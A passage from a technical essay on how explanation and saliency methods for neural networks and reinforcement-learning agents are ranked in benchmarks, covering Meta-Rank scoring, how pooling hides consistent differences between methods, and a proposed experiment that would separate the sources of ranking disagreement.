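κ_p − κ_q = L(p, q)

where κ is a method's Meta-Rank score. If p wins 20 of 26 cases, L is log(20/6), or 1.20, so p's score should be 1.20 higher than q's. Eight methods give 28 such equations for only eight scores. Usually no set of scores satisfies all of them, and the result is a compromise. The formula also needs a special rule when one method always beats another, because L is then infinite.

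Multiplying each input by its gradient came first with 2.32, and integrated gradients came second with 2.07. The gap of 0.25 corresponds to the first method beating the second in about 56% of the test cases, or 14 or 15 out of 26, which is close to even. Last place is much clearer, since Deconvolution, an older method, scored −3.97.

Of the 26 cases, ten use satellite images, six use food, six use the general photographs of ImageNet and four use scenes. Satellite images have the most votes because Duan and colleagues had trained more networks on them. A team with a different collection of networks could get a different winner from the same formula.

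Pooling results can hide consistent differences between methods, as it does in the Atari benchmark. With black fill, Occlusion Sensitivity ranked above SARFA on the Q-value in all four games and below it on the advantage in all four. Pooling the eight results gives P = 0.5 and L = 0, which is a tie, but the choice is clear for someone who knows whether they are asking about the Q-value or the advantage.

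The ranking also depends on the mix of test cases. If a team used the Q-value in all four games and the advantage in only two, Occlusion Sensitivity would win four cases to two. With the reverse mix, SARFA would win by the same margin, even though the individual measurements would be unchanged.

Average ranks have the same weakness. On LATEC's images, two methods had similar, middling average ranks across the 11 faithfulness metrics: 7.5 for LRP Attention and 7.1 for multiplying the input by its gradient. But LRP Attention came first on three metrics and 16th or 17th on three others. Its ranks had a standard deviation of 6.0, more than the 4.9 expected from ranks drawn at random between 1 and 17.

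Klein and colleagues report the standard deviation beside the average, which at least shows readers how much the scores vary. A pooled score is a sensible guide for someone who will face the same mix of cases as the benchmark, but an engineer with one PPO agent and one question about it needs the results for that kind of case.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A harder task may lower every method's score by the same amount, and this leaves the ranking unchanged. Only effects that differ between methods can reorder them. A method's score in one test, relative to the other methods, can be written as

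score = method + method × task + method × model + method × metric + noise

where "method × task" is how much better or worse the method does on this task than it does on average, and likewise for the model and the metric. To estimate these parts separately, researchers would need to train several agents with each algorithm on every task, apply every explanation method to every agent, and score every explanation with every metric. They could then compare rankings in pairs.

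| Pair of rankings | Causes of disagreement |
|---|---|
| Same agent, two separate samples of states | Noise from the choice of states |
| Two training runs, same algorithm and task | The above, plus differences between individual networks |
| Two algorithms, same task | The above, plus the algorithm |
| Two tasks, same algorithm | Noise and individual networks, plus the task |
| Two metrics, same agent, states and explanations | The metric |

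Most existing studies lack the second row. If the rankings of the methods differ as much between two PPO agents as between a PPO agent and a DQN agent, the algorithm isn't the cause.

The agents should play about equally well, so that differences in skill aren't mistaken for differences between algorithms. Agents on the same task should be tested on the same states. Each method and metric that hides part of the input should be run with every fill in turn, which would show how much of a method's success comes from using the same fill as the metric. At least one metric should work for every agent, such as whether the agent still picks the same action.

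Such an experiment is feasible. The 160 agents in the attention study already have the right structure, with ten training runs for each combination of four games and four algorithms. Running five saliency methods on 1,000 states per agent would produce 800,000 maps. At Huber and colleagues' limit of three seconds per map, that would take about four weeks on one machine for a single fill, or about a day on 30 machines.

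Comparing rankings between ordinary games such as Breakout and Pac-Man would still not show whether the screens or the rewards caused a difference, because the games differ in both. The attention study used two versions of Pong that avoid this problem. Both showed the same two balls, but in one version only the first ball earned points, and in the other both did, though in different ways. Agents trained on the first version concentrated on the first ball, and those trained on the second concentrated on the other. Researchers could show both groups the same screens, so any consistent difference in how the methods ranked would come from what the agents had learned under the two sets of rules.
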